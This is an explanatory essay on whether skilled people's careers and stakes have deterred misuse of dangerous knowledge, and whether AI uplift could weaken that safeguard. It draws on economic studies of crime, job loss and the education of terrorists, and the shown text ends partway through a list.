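# Opportunity cost of skilled labour as a hidden safeguard against misuse

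## What is the claim about skill, motive and misuse?

The opportunity cost of a choice is whatever a person gives up by making it. A student who spends four years at university pays the fees and also gives up four years of wages. Crime has an opportunity cost too. A person who spends a year preparing an offence gives up a year of lawful earnings and, if arrested, may also lose their career, reputation, family life and freedom.

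People with rare and dangerous skills usually have a lot to lose. A virologist or a senior security engineer has trained for many years and has a good salary, colleagues and a reputation in their field. Very few such people have ever used their knowledge to harm strangers on a large scale, and one proposed reason is that they would have to give up too much. If that is right, the labour market has provided part of the world's protection against the misuse of science as a side effect, without any government planning it or any agency checking that it still works.

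The idea now matters in practice because AI systems can give expert help to people with no training. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), the leading AI developers and government AI institutes both treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI as a credible concern. Anyone assessing that concern needs a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause a harm, by what general route, how often and with what result. A threat model could be badly wrong if it assumes that everyone else would behave as well as today's experts do if given the same abilities.

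In this debate, ability means being able to carry out a harmful act, through one's own skill or with tools and help. Motive means wanting to do so enough to try. A person's stake is what they would lose if the authorities caught them. The filter is the supposed tendency of people with dangerous skills to have so much to lose that they won't misuse those skills.

The strongest version of the claim is that large-scale harm has required both ability and motive, and that the years of training needed to gain the ability also give a person a career and something to lose. The people most able to cause harm have therefore been less willing than others to do it, which is largely why catastrophes have been rare. A tool that gave people the ability without the career would add more danger than the record of past experts suggests, because some of its users would have almost nothing to lose.

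### From Joy to Amodei

The fear that technology will empower dangerous individuals is older than the argument about careers. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an influential case for it in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy observed that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require neither large facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote, and he expected this to empower "extreme individuals".

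In Joy's account, the difficulty of obtaining materials and industrial facilities had protected the world, and careers played no part. Joy comes closest to the subject in an aside about Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Joy remarks that we are lucky Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist. This was luck if skill and motive are independent of each other. A believer in the filter would reply that it makes molecular biologists with Kaczynski's intentions scarce.

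Nearly two decades later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the same assumption more exactly in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. The danger from an easy and destructive technology depends on how many of these people have the means to use it. Bostrom supposes that any random person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting mass destruction, whether out of ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. If N people have the ability and a fraction p of them have the motive, then about N × p people have both. If a technology makes N large enough, disaster is close to certain, however small p is.

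Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, changed the argument by proposing that p is not the same for everyone. In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he said that humanity had been safer because few people are both highly educated and eager to do something horrific. He asked why someone with a doctorate and a well-paid job would risk their life, reputation and legacy, even if they were completely evil. He worried that AI "could break that correlation".

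Amodei gives a fuller version of the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that quotes Joy at length. Amodei writes that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated", meaning that people with more of one tend to have less of the other. Someone able to cause an epidemic is probably a resourceful PhD with a promising career, "a stable and disciplined personality, and a lot to lose". Amodei treats the known exceptions, including Kaczynski, the biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, as famous because they are unusual, and argues in a footnote that the negative correlation is compatible with many terrorists being well educated. On this account, AI would give the "disturbed loner", who has the motive but lacks the discipline, the capability of a virologist.

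This can happen without any change in people's motives. Once everyone has the ability, it can no longer correlate with motive, and everyone with the motive also has the ability. Amodei expects a substantial number of these people to begin attacking, as already happens with crimes that require little skill, such as school shootings. If p is lower among experts than among the public, the people a new tool adds to N are on average more dangerous than the experts already included.

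The interview and the essay make different arguments, which matters for testing them. In the interview, Amodei makes a pure opportunity-cost argument. He assumes the person is "completely evil" and is deterred only by what they would lose. The essay adds that the person has a stable and disciplined personality, and such a person might refrain even with nothing to lose. The essay supports the correlation only with its description of this person and the rarity of counterexamples. This is thin evidence for a claim about a whole population, and Amodei himself qualifies the claim with "may".

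### Why an expert might hold back

The PhD Amodei describes has a salary, something to lose and an even temper, and most PhDs have also absorbed professional ethics. Any of these could explain why experts rarely attack. These explanations lead to different expectations about deskilling, in which new tools let untrained people do what used to require training.

The lawful earnings a person gives up to prepare an attack are an opportunity cost in the textbook sense. A difficult attack takes months to prepare, and a well-paid person loses more pay by spending those months on it. Deskilling shortens the work, so everyone, including experts, gives up less. If this explanation is right, new offenders should come mainly from the badly paid and the unemployed, who have little or no pay to lose, and experts should offend more where their pay is poor. The explanation says little about anything a person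 can do in the evenings without losing wages.

A stake differs from an opportunity cost because a person loses it only if they are arrested. It does little to deter someone who is confident of staying anonymous, and even less to deter someone who expects to die in the attack. Non-experts have stakes too. An accountant with a mortgage and two children would still have one after acquiring a tool that could do a virologist's work. If stakes are what restrain experts, the danger from deskilling comes from members of the public who have little to lose. An expert whose career collapses also becomes more dangerous, even if their character stays the same.

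The career itself may restrain nobody. Ten years of study weed out many people who are impulsive, unstable or unable to work with others, and those who finish may never have been likely to attack anyone. Training would then act as a screen, which a tool that makes training unnecessary would remove. The people who gained the ability to cause harm would include those whom a doctoral programme would have turned down, while sacked experts would remain as harmless as they were in work. However, a long plot demands as much patience as a doctorate. If a tool still leaves its user months of careful work, impatient people will still fail, a possibility that Amodei grants.

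The remaining explanation is that training changes people. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay that first appeared in The Guardian, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history and that computers have separated them. His early example is the "script kiddie", who attacks computers with tools written by others and understands neither the tools nor the computers. Schneier says that people with ability but no skill are often outsiders who aren't bound by professional norms. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to destroy a bridge, but he argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long process of acquiring such skills "also instills a moral and ethical code".

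On Schneier's account, even prosperous and even-tempered hobbyists are a new risk, because they never learned the ethical code that comes with formal training. A trained expert who loses a job still has that code. If Schneier is right, self-taught experts should offend more than formally trained ones on the same income, which we would not expect if earnings or stake were the explanation. However, his evidence is that murderous doctors are rare, which fits the other explanations just as well. Joy was less confident in the existing ethic. In 2000 he proposed, among other things, that scientists and engineers adopt a strong code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath, which they would hardly need if their training already supplied one.

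On any of these explanations, a tool that replaces training weakens the protection. The explanations differ on who becomes dangerous and what the remedy is. Secure jobs for scientists help prevent misuse if skilled people are restrained by their earnings or by what they stand to lose, but are almost irrelevant if temperament or ethics restrains them.

The rarity of attacks can also be explained without a filter. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* (2026), Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away thinking that biological weapons are rare because they are both hard to make and bad weapons. An attacker can neither time nor aim an epidemic. Olvera argues that people who want to cause harm still choose the means most likely to achieve their goal, and that for nearly any goal some other means is cheaper and more predictable.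 Experts would then refrain for the same reason as everyone else. AI might change little, since it makes the other means easier too. Olvera does not rule out a shift, and mentions that large economic upheavals could leave more people with a grievance.

### A rule for the choice

The parts of the argument are easier to keep apart as a comparison of gains and costs. A person attempts the act when

q × V > T + c × K

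Here q is the chance of success, and V is what success is worth to that person, in money, revenge or service to a cause. T is the lawful earnings they give up, c is the chance that the authorities catch them, and K is the stake. V, T and K have to be in the same unit.

Earnings and stake are costs on the right-hand side. Temperament and ethics mostly act on the left. A person who is horrified by the result places zero or negative value on success, and would refuse even if T and K were zero. Olvera's explanation also belongs on the left, since it says q and V are low for everybody. V there has to mean the advantage over the attacker's next-best method, because nobody needs a hard method to get what an easy one would give them.

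Dividing both sides by q gives the bar that V has to clear:

V > (T + c × K) / q

Skill raises T and K, which lifts this bar, but it also raises q, the chance of success, which lowers the bar. The filter exists only if training makes a person harder to tempt, which happens only if training raises T + c × K by a larger percentage than it raises q.

AI mainly affects q. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes misuse as cases where the user supplies the harmful aim and AI changes what that user can accomplish. The size of the change depends on the user's own expertise, the task, the model's reliability and access to whatever else the task requires. The paper does not assume that help always improves performance, and it calls for comparison with a defined baseline. The gain in a person's performance from AI help, compared with the same person using other available means, is usually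 called uplift. AI can also lower T by cutting the time an attempt takes, but it does not in itself raise K for a user who already had little to lose.

The figures in this table are invented, and only their relations to one another matter.

| Person | q | T | c | K | Cost, T + c × K | V needed to attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a career | 0.50 | 100 | 0.5 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
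| Expert who has lost the career | 0.50 | 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| Untrained person with little to lose | 0.05 | 20 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 1,000 |
| The same untrained person with AI help | 0.25 | 10 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 160 |

Suppose that success is worth 500 to each of them. The expert with a career compares an expected gain of 250 with a cost of 1,000 and stays at work. The untrained person compares 25 with 50 and also does nothing, but because the attempt would probably fail. With AI help, the same person compares 125 with 40 and goes ahead. An expert who has lost their career compares 250 with 50 and also goes ahead. The filter can therefore fail when ability spreads to people with little to lose, or when people who already have the ability lose what they had at stake.

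The filter holds in these figures because training multiplies the chance of success by ten but the costs by twenty, which makes the expert's bar twice as high as that of the untrained person without help. The result is fragile, though. If the untrained person's chance of success were 0.01 instead of 0.05, their bar would be 5,000, and the expert would be easier to tempt. For the hardest acts, where an amateur has almost no chance, the expert's stake would have to be enormous to outweigh the better odds that training brings. Amateurs stay away from such acts because they lack the ability, and the stake offsets only some of the temptation that training creates for the expert. It can still offset a good deal, since this expert's bar would be 100 without the career.

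The chance of capture is another weak point, because a large stake deters only people who think they might lose it. Amodei notes that highly capable attackers tend to be hard to catch, so skill may lower c as well as raise K. If c is 0.1 for the expert with a career, the cost falls from 1,000 to 280 and the bar from 2,000 to 560, well below the untrained person's 1,000.

The rule also implies that the filter cannot stop people with a very strong motive. Someone to whom success is worth 10,000 exceeds every threshold in the table, and the members of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual are such people by definition, willing to act even when they would lose a great deal. The filter makes a difference for experts with a moderate motive, here those whose V lies between 100 and 2,000. The size of the safeguard depends on how many real experts fall in that range, which is unknown. Having a great deal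 to lose also does not restrain people who never think about consequences such as prison, and Amodei describes most individual attackers as disturbed and unpredictable.

### What the claim needs

The filter is a safeguard that AI could remove only if skilled people offend less than others. The fair comparison is between people who could carry out the same kind of act, because it isn't evidence about motive when amateurs don't attempt something they couldn't do.

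The claim also requires that skilled people offend less because of what they would lose. If they offend less because of temperament or professional ethics, giving untrained people an expert's abilities is still dangerous, but the safeguard being lost is not opportunity cost. Mass redundancies among scientists would then be less alarming than the claim implies.

Finally, the claim requires skill to have been the scarcest ingredient. If materials, facilities or the wish to use such weapons have been scarcer, a tool that supplies know-how removes a barrier that was stopping few people. Specialists disagree about this. Much of the reassurance in biology rests on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and working with others and that written instructions do not convey. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), draw on about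 60 years of combined laboratory experience at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to argue that inexperience is a poor safeguard, because the simplest forms of misuse require only foundational skills. If they are right, people with enough skill have long outnumbered elite virologists, and something other than a shortage of skill has kept nearly all of them from misusing it.

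## Do skilled people commit less crime because they have more to lose?

Attacks by experts are too rare to show what stops experts from carrying them out. Since the late 1960s, economists have instead used theft, assault and fraud, which are common enough to count, to study whether people with better lawful prospects break the law less.

The founding model comes from Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment*, and the rule for the choice in the previous section follows his reasoning. In his model, some people become criminals because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, even if their basic motives are the same. Prison costs a high earner more than a low earner because a prisoner loses earnings as well as freedom.

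Becker expected crime to fall if people could earn more legally or if "education" made them more law-abiding. He combined both influences in one catch-all variable, and economists have had trouble separating them ever since.

Becker's analysis also suggests that having more to lose may deter people less than it seems to. Offenders generally appear to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, and Becker showed that people who like risk would behave this way. They would find an offence more attractive if the chance of conviction were halved and the penalty doubled, even though the average loss would be the same. Among such people, a skilled offender with twice as much to lose and half the chance of arrest would therefore be easier to tempt than an unskilled one.

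### Crimes that reward skill

Lance Lochner, an economist at the University of Western Ontario, added skill to the model in *Education, Work, and Crime* (2004). He assumes that people divide their time between work, learning and crime. Learning raises their wage, so they lose more pay for each hour they spend on crime and each year they spend in prison. What people learn at school or at work adds little to the proceeds of shoplifting or assault, so education should reduce those crimes. It can add a good deal to the proceeds of forgery, fraud and embezzlement, so education could increase or reduce those.

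In a simplified version of the model, extra skill makes a person less likely to offend when

χ < w + πβγ

Here χ is how much a unit of skill adds to the proceeds of crime, and w is how much it adds to lawful pay. The last term is the extra loss that skilled people expect from prison: π reflects the chance of punishment, β is how much weight they give to the future, and γ is how much more they have to lose for each unit of skill. For street crime, χ is close to zero, so skill deters it. Where skill adds more to earnings from crime than to lawful pay, it deters crime only if the prospect of prison makes up the difference. This is why it matters how much hackers can earn lawfully and from crime.

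The evidence on street crime fits the model. In an American survey of men aged 20 to 23 in 1980, 33% of those with 10 or 11 years of schooling reported some income from crime, compared with 24% of those who stopped after graduating from high school and 17% of those who went on to college.

For white-collar crime, Lochner had to use arrest records, comparing age groups with different amounts of schooling within the same state. An extra year of average schooling was associated with slightly over 10% fewer arrests for both violent crime and property crime, but 11% more arrests for white-collar crime (forgery and counterfeiting, fraud, and embezzlement). The standard error on the white-collar estimate was 7.3 percentage points, so the true figure could range from a small fall to a rise of about a quarter. The data do not establish that education increases white-collar crime, but they also do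 not show the deterrent effect seen in street crime. Arrest records may also understate offending by educated people if educated offenders are better at avoiding arrest.

Age shows a similar contrast. Arrests for violent and property crime peak between 16 and 18 and then fall quickly, while white-collar arrests peak later and fall more slowly. Lochner argues that theories based on growing maturity or on ties to family and community cannot easily explain the difference, since they should apply to every kind of crime. For embezzlement, though, a simpler explanation is that few 17-year-olds have jobs that give them access to other people's money.

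### What a year of school changes

People who dislike school may also be more inclined to crime, so comparing dropouts with graduates could overstate how much schooling reduces crime. Lochner and Moretti (2002), in *The Effect of Education on Crime*, avoided this problem by using changes in the law. Between 1914 and 1974, American states changed the number of years of compulsory schooling several times, sometimes reducing it. Two men born in the same state a few years apart could therefore face different requirements for reasons unrelated to their characters.

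Lochner and Moretti (2004) used the 1960, 1970 and 1980 censuses to estimate how schooling affects the chance of being in prison or jail. Between 0.5% and 0.7% of men aged 20 to 60 were incarcerated in those years, and an extra year of schooling cut the chance by about 0.1 percentage points for white men and 0.37 for black men. These estimates were close to those from a simple comparison of more and less educated men, which suggests that schooling itself reduces crime and that the gap does not exist only because crime-prone boys leave school early.

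In a 2020 review, *Education and crime*, Lochner reports that an extra year of average schooling reduced arrests for murder and assault by almost 30%, for car theft by 20%, and for burglary and larceny by about 6%. It made almost no difference to arrests for robbery, and arrests for rape went up.

The design can show that schooling reduces crime, but not how. Lochner and Moretti list three possible routes: schooling raises wages, may change what a person can gain from crime, and may make people more patient or more averse to risk. A law that keeps a boy in school for another year can do all of these at once, and the prison figures measure only the combined effect. To separate the effect of earnings from that of character, a study would need people whose pay changed while their upbringing and education stayed the same.

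The pattern across offences doesn't settle the question either. Burglary and larceny fell much less than murder and assault, whereas one might expect crimes committed for money to fall most if lost wages were the main restraint. But murder also carries the longest sentences, which cost high earners the most pay and which patient people take most seriously, so both explanations fit the result. In his review, Lochner leans towards earnings. The overall fall in arrests is close to the result of multiplying the extra pay from a year of schooling by other economists' estimates of how wages affect crime. This shows only that earnings could account for the whole effect.

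Several findings point away from wages:

- **Women.** In *The Effect of Education and School Quality on Female Crime* (2017), Cano-Urbina and Lochner found that schooling reduced American women's arrests for violent and property crime but not for white-collar crime. Yet schooling had little effect on how much these women worked. According to Lochner's review, it improved their marriage prospects and led them to have more children. A family is a stake, but it isn't a wage.
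- **Later reforms.** Bell, Costa and Machin (2022), in *Why does education reduce crime?*, studied American states that raised the school-leaving age between 1980 and 2010. Crime fell and stayed lower, but mostly not because of better education. A summary of an earlier version by the labour economics institute IZA reports very modest effects on schooling and wages at best. The economists' explanation is that teenagers who stay out of trouble while at school tend to stay out of it later.
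- **School as an occupation.** Witte and Tauchen, in *Work and Crime*, followed a group of young men and found that going to work and going to school reduced offending by virtually identical amounts, although only one of them brings in a wage.

Differences in offending also appear before careers begin. Lochner found large gaps at age 15 between boys who would later finish high school and those who would not, when neither group had a career to lose.

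The compulsory-schooling laws also kept pupils in high school without sending more of them to university. Only simpler comparisons are available for higher levels of education. Lochner's review reports little further effect on imprisonment beyond high school in the United States, and an Italian study found no evidence that finishing university reduces crime. So few graduates go to prison that their imprisonment rate could not fall much further. Still, the best evidence that education deters crime comes from teenagers who would otherwise have dropped out, who are very different from people with doctorates.

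### When the job disappears

Layoffs offer a better test than the schooling studies because a worker's pay drops while their education and upbringing stay the same. Economists focus on mass layoffs because a firm that dismisses a third of its workforce is usually reacting to its own troubles, not to one employee's behaviour. They compare the dismissed workers with similar workers who kept their jobs, both before and after the layoff.

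*Job Displacement and Crime*, by Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues, examined layoffs and criminal charges among 361,385 Norwegian men aged 18 to 40 who had worked full-time at the same plant for at least two years. Among men who were laid off, charges rose by about 20% in the year of the layoff, and the effect then weakened. Property crime rose most, by about 60%, but violent, drink, drug and serious traffic offences also increased. The chance of a charge rose by 0.38 percentage points from a base of about 2%, so roughly 4 more men in every 1,000 were charged.

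The overall result was similar in Brazil, although it is poorer and more violent and has less generous benefits. *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) linked the job histories of male workers in formal employment to criminal cases from 2009 to 2017. The chance of prosecution rose by 23% on average over the four years after a mass layoff. Prosecutions rose by 43% for economically motivated crime and by 17% for violent crime. The absolute change was again small, at a little over one extra prosecution a year for every 1,000 dismissed workers.

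*Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia*, by Khanna, Medina and colleagues, found more arrests in Medellín among dismissed workers and among other young people in their families. The increase was smaller for workers in booming industries, who had better chances of finding another lawful job. The opportunity-cost explanation predicts this difference, but these workers may also have been short of money for less time.

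Losing a job changes several things, and some of the studies can partly separate them. In Norway, property crime by laid-off men rose as much at weekends as on working days, which suggests that they needed money and did not just have more free time. Drink, drug and traffic offences rose mainly on working days, when a job would have kept the men busy. Violent and drug offences were already rising in the year before the recorded layoff, probably because the men were distressed about losing their jobs, though Rege and colleagues cannot rule out that some lost their jobs because of a charge. An earlier Norwegian study, *The effect of plant closure on crime*, found 14% more charges among unmarried men after a closure but no increase in property crime. Closure had hardly reduced those men's later earnings.

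The most revealing evidence comes from Brazil's unemployment insurance. Workers could claim again only if at least 16 months had passed since the layoff that led to their previous claim, so Britto and colleagues compared workers just on either side of that limit. Those who qualified were 21% less likely to be prosecuted in the following six months, enough to cancel the effect of losing the job, though the estimate is imprecise. The difference disappeared when the payments ended. In a separate comparison, arrests of people in the act of committing a crime rose by 36% immediately after benefits ran out.

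Unemployment benefits do not restore a lost career, and they reduce the gain from taking a new formal job because the payments then stop. If a forgone career were the main restraint on crime, benefits should have done little to reduce it. Britto and colleagues conclude that lack of cash and psychological stress drive most of the effect. In the choice rule, a cash shortage raises V, the gain from crime, because stolen money is worth more to someone who can't pay the rent. Evidence from Denmark complicates this account. In *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime*, Bennett and Ouazad (2020) studied long-serving workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1990 and 1994. In the 2018 working paper, they report that benefits did not significantly offset the effect of lost earnings on crime.

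Skilled workers seem to react to losing a job much as others do. In Brazil, the percentage increase in prosecutions after job loss was the same at every level of education and varied little with earnings. It was far larger among young workers and those who had not been in the job long. The half of the sample that reacted more averaged about 29 years old and 13 months in the job, while the half that reacted less averaged about 33 years old and 24 months. So people who lost more established jobs were less likely to turn to crime, probably because they had more savings and larger severance payments.

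If careers were what kept skilled people honest, the effect should have been larger for those with better careers, so the result counts somewhat against the filter. But workers in both halves had about ten years of schooling on average, so it is weak evidence about scientists. A dismissed engineer also keeps a degree, a reputation and a reasonable hope of another job, so a layoff removes T for a while and leaves much of K in place. Losing a job because the skill itself had become worthless, as some people fear will happen with AI, would take away more. Finally, a group that rarely offends would still have few offenders after the same percentage increase.

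### What skilled offenders had to lose

Criminologists had the idea of a stake before Becker did. In *Social Disorganization and Stake in Conformity* (1957), the sociologist Jackson Toby argued that all young people are tempted to break the law, but that a boy who does well at school risks his future career as well as punishment, while a boy who is failing risks only punishment. Because this stake is a future career rather than a current salary, it can explain why the gap in offending already exists at 15, though a difference in temperament would explain the gap equally well.

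In *Crime in the Making* (1993), Robert Sampson and John Laub tried to separate the effect of having something to lose from earlier differences between people, using records of Boston boys whom earlier researchers had followed into adulthood. Delinquent boys who later found steady work and a strong marriage committed fewer crimes as adults than boys with similar histories who did not. This suggests that gaining something to lose later in life can still restrain people. However, jobs and marriages were not assigned at random, and the men who obtained them may already have been changing.

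Most studies of skilled criminals rely on interviews, often with prisoners, who have been caught at least once. These studies cannot show how many people with the same skills stayed honest, but they are still useful for learning how offenders acquired their skills. Edwin Sutherland based *The Professional Thief* (1937) on one thief's account of his trade, in which established thieves chose and taught the newcomers. Peter Letkemann interviewed Canadian safecrackers and bank robbers for *Crime as Work* (1973) and found that they had also learned from experienced offenders, sometimes in prison.

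A safecracker's apprenticeship gave him the skill and a circle of criminal friends, but unlike a scientist's, it did not lead to a lawful career, so he had no more to lose than before. Skills that criminals can teach each other therefore lack this safeguard against misuse. Advanced biology has mostly been different, because people learn it in universities and companies that also employ them.

In a 1953 article on naive cheque forgers, the sociologist Edwin Lemert described people who had often come from respectable backgrounds and held ordinary jobs, and who had learned nothing from other criminals. Many had become isolated through divorce, unemployment, drinking or gambling before they wrote a bad cheque. They resemble the expert in the earlier table who has lost a career, because they already had the ability to commit the crime and then lost what had restrained them. But many people lose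 a marriage or a job without forging anything, and we cannot tell from Lemert's cases how much the loss raised the risk.

Embezzlers are the hardest case for the filter, because they still had their careers when they began to steal. For *Other People's Money* (1953), Donald Cressey interviewed people imprisoned for abusing positions of financial trust. They had typically taken their jobs in good faith. Later they ran into a money problem they felt unable to admit to anyone, realised they could use their position to solve it secretly, and told themselves they were only borrowing.

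In Cressey's account, a good job can contribute to crime in two ways that the argument about opportunity cost leaves out. It provides the opportunity, since only someone with access to the accounts can falsify them. It can also provide the motive, because people may steal to protect their reputation. Having a lot to lose deters people who are comfortable with their lives, but it can push them towards crime when they are about to lose what they have and think a secret offence would save it.

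### From theft to mass harm

In Norway and Brazil, losing a job had its largest effect on crimes that bring in money, and that effect is the least applicable to attacks meant to kill large numbers of people. Someone who has lost their wages can replace some of them by stealing, but a mass killing brings in no income unless it is part of an extortion scheme or a state or group pays for it. Unemployment benefits may therefore prevent burglaries without deterring someone who wants revenge or the end of the world.

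The increases in violence are more relevant to misuse. Britto and colleagues found 32% more prosecutions for homicide after job loss, and offences with no obvious profit, such as damaging property, also became more common. Distress can therefore make people more destructive, as well as more likely to commit crimes for gain. But someone can commit most of these offences in a moment of anger, whereas a sophisticated attack requires the person to stay angry and work competently for months.

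These figures also give estimates of the filter's strength among experts that are too far apart to use in a threat model. If each extra year of education cut offending by 11%, and this continued for the ten years between leaving school early and finishing a doctorate, people with doctorates would offend about a third as often as early school leavers. With the 30% a year estimated for murder and assault, they would offend about one thirty-fifth as often. If the effect stops at high school, as the plainer comparisons suggest, most of those ten years would make no difference.

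If losing a job raised Bostrom's p, the fraction of able people with the motive for mass harm, by a fifth, as it does for ordinary crime in Norway, dismissing every expert would raise the danger from them by only a fifth. A tool that gave ten times as many people the same ability would raise the danger tenfold, if the newcomers had the same p. Mass harm may not follow the pattern of ordinary crime, but the layoff studies don't suggest that unemployment alone makes large numbers of harmless people dangerous.

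Cressey's point about opportunity carries over most directly. A job in a laboratory gives a scientist materials, equipment and the trust of colleagues, much as a job in a bank gives a cashier access to the money. A career that gives experts a reason not to do harm can also give them the opportunity to do it, so employers cannot rely on a good salary in place of supervision. AI advice can replace some of an expert's knowledge, but it does not by itself give an outsider an insider's access.

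## Why are many terrorists well educated?

Terrorism is closer than theft or assault to the harm that the filter is supposed to prevent, because terrorists plan their violence, often direct it at strangers and seldom make money from it. In most of the groups that researchers have studied, terrorists are neither poorer nor less educated than their neighbours, although we would expect them to be if good prospects held people back.

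### Militants and their neighbours

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many politicians and academics called for more aid and schooling to end terrorism. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism*, Krueger and Malečková (2003) tested the underlying assumption that poverty and lack of education lead to terrorism. They used articles in Hezbollah's weekly newspaper to compare 129 members of its military wing who died between 1982 and 1994 with 120,796 Lebanese people aged 15 to 38 from a 1996 survey. About 47% of the fighters had reached at least secondary school, compared with 38% of the population. About 28% of the fighters were poor, compared with 33% of the population, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

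The articles reported schooling for only 78 of the fighters and enough detail to judge poverty for only 50. Most of the fighters died in attacks on military posts or similar operations, and only three died in suicide attacks. Once Krueger and Malečková adjusted for region and age, neither poverty nor schooling had a statistically significant link to being a fighter across Lebanon as a whole. The fighters were also no more likely than other people to have been to university, though many died too young to have had the chance. So the figures provide no evidence that poverty or lack of schooling produced these militants, but they also provide little evidence about people with advanced skills.

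Members of the Jewish Underground, which attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s, are harder to reconcile with the idea that experts avoid violence because they have good careers to lose. Krueger and Malečková's list of 27 people closely involved includes engineers, a chemist, a combat pilot and a computer programmer, all of whom risked such careers by taking part.

Krueger and Malečková suggest two reasons why militants might be well educated. Terrorism may resemble a violent form of politics, and educated people take a greater part in politics. Organisations may also prefer educated recruits, who tend to be more committed and find it easier to fit in abroad. If education draws people towards political violence, it increases motive, which weakens the filter. If organisations simply choose educated recruits, we learn nothing about how many educated people wanted to join.

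Opinion polls offer limited evidence, because no recruiter chooses the respondents. In a December 2001 poll of 1,357 Palestinians, 90% of students and 87% of merchants, farmers and professionals supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 74% of the unemployed. Sympathy for violence was no weaker among people with better prospects. But respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster that they approve of an attack, and opportunity cost matters only to someone thinking of carrying one out.

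The general population may also be the wrong comparison. In *Who Becomes a Terrorist?* (2011), the political scientist Alexander Lee compared Bengali independence activists who used violence with those who did not. The violent activists were better educated than the average Bengali and had better jobs, but they were less educated and less wealthy than the peaceful ones. We would expect this if education drew people into politics and having more to lose then kept some of them from violence.

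### The engineers

Engineers have a practical skill and, in much of the Middle East, a prestigious title. *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (Gambetta and Hertog, 2009) covers 404 named members of violent Islamist groups in Muslim countries and identifies the education of 284. Of these, 69% had at least started higher education, whereas about 12% of young people in the Arab world enrolled during the 1980s.

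Gambetta and Hertog also knew what 178 of them had studied, and 78 of those (44%) were engineers. Engineering students made up about 18% of male students in the militants' home countries. Gaps in the records are unlikely to explain the difference. Even if nobody with missing information was an engineer, engineers would still be 19% of the whole sample, compared with about 3.5% of working men in those countries.

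Gambetta and Hotog found no evidence that the groups recruited engineers to make weapons. Most attacks used simple technology, a few specialists usually did the technical work, and many engineers in Hamas held management posts. If they are right, we have to explain why engineers were more willing to join, and that willingness is a problem for Schneier's view that professional training instils a moral code. Terrorist engineers are rare, as he says, but engineers are several times more common among violent Islamists than the number of engineering students would lead us to expect.

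Gambetta and Hertog think engineers are over-represented among militants because of both frustrated ambition and a certain mindset. Governments in the region had told engineers they would lead their countries' modernisation. From the 1970s the economies faltered, and the jobs that remained often went to people with connections. But in Saudi Arabia, employers wanted more engineers than the universities produced, and engineers were not over-represented among Saudi militants. Across two samples, only 2 of the 20 Saudis whose field of study was known had studied engineering.

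The Saudi exception also fits the opportunity-cost argument, since an engineer with a good job has more to lose. In the choice rule, a bad job market can raise V, by giving people a grievance, and lower T and K, by leaving them less to give up. A comparison of countries cannot show which effect mattered more, and 20 people is a very small sample. A strong market for engineers also did not keep other Saudis out of terrorism, since 15 of the attackers on 11 September 2001 were Saudi.

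Doctors and scientists faced the same bad job markets as engineers but more often stayed in peaceful Islamist movements. Among graduates in engineering, medicine and science, engineers made up 77% of those in the violent groups and 40% of those in the non-violent ones. Gambetta and Hertog think that engineering attracts people who like order and clear answers, and that radical Islamism offers both. In a 1984 survey of male academics in the United States, 46% of engineers were both religious and conservative, compared with 22% of natural scientists and 11% of social scientists. Students showed the same ranking early in their courses, so engineering probably attracts such people more than it creates them.

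The opinions of American lecturers are only indirect evidence about the conduct of militants in Egypt. The pattern across ideologies is better evidence, because a shortage of jobs would not by itself push engineers towards one kind of extremism. Gambetta and Hertog report in their later book, *Engineers of jihad*, that engineers are absent from left-wing extremism, where social scientists and humanities students are prominent, though their article mentions exceptions in Turkey and Iran. If a degree selects people partly by temperament, it may select for patience and ability without excluding those whom a violent cause would attract. Long training would then be a less reliable screen than the argument about stable and disciplined experts assumes.

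### Volunteers and recruits

All these studies describe people who became militants, and no one has a matching list of those who offered to join and were turned away. The findings could therefore reflect a selection effect, a false impression that arises because we observe only some of the cases. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita modelled this possibility formally in *The Quality of Terror* (2005). In his model, terrorists can be well educated even though opportunity cost works as economists expect.

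The argument has four steps:

1. People choose between ordinary work and volunteering for a terrorist organisation, and they volunteer only if they value it more than the life they could otherwise have.
2. Able and educated people can usually find better work, so they have more to give up. Most volunteers are therefore people with little ability or education.
3. The organisation has more volunteers than it needs and picks the ablest.
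4. In a recession, able people lose some of their lawful prospects and more of them volunteer. The organisation can then choose better recruits, even if it carries out no more attacks than before.

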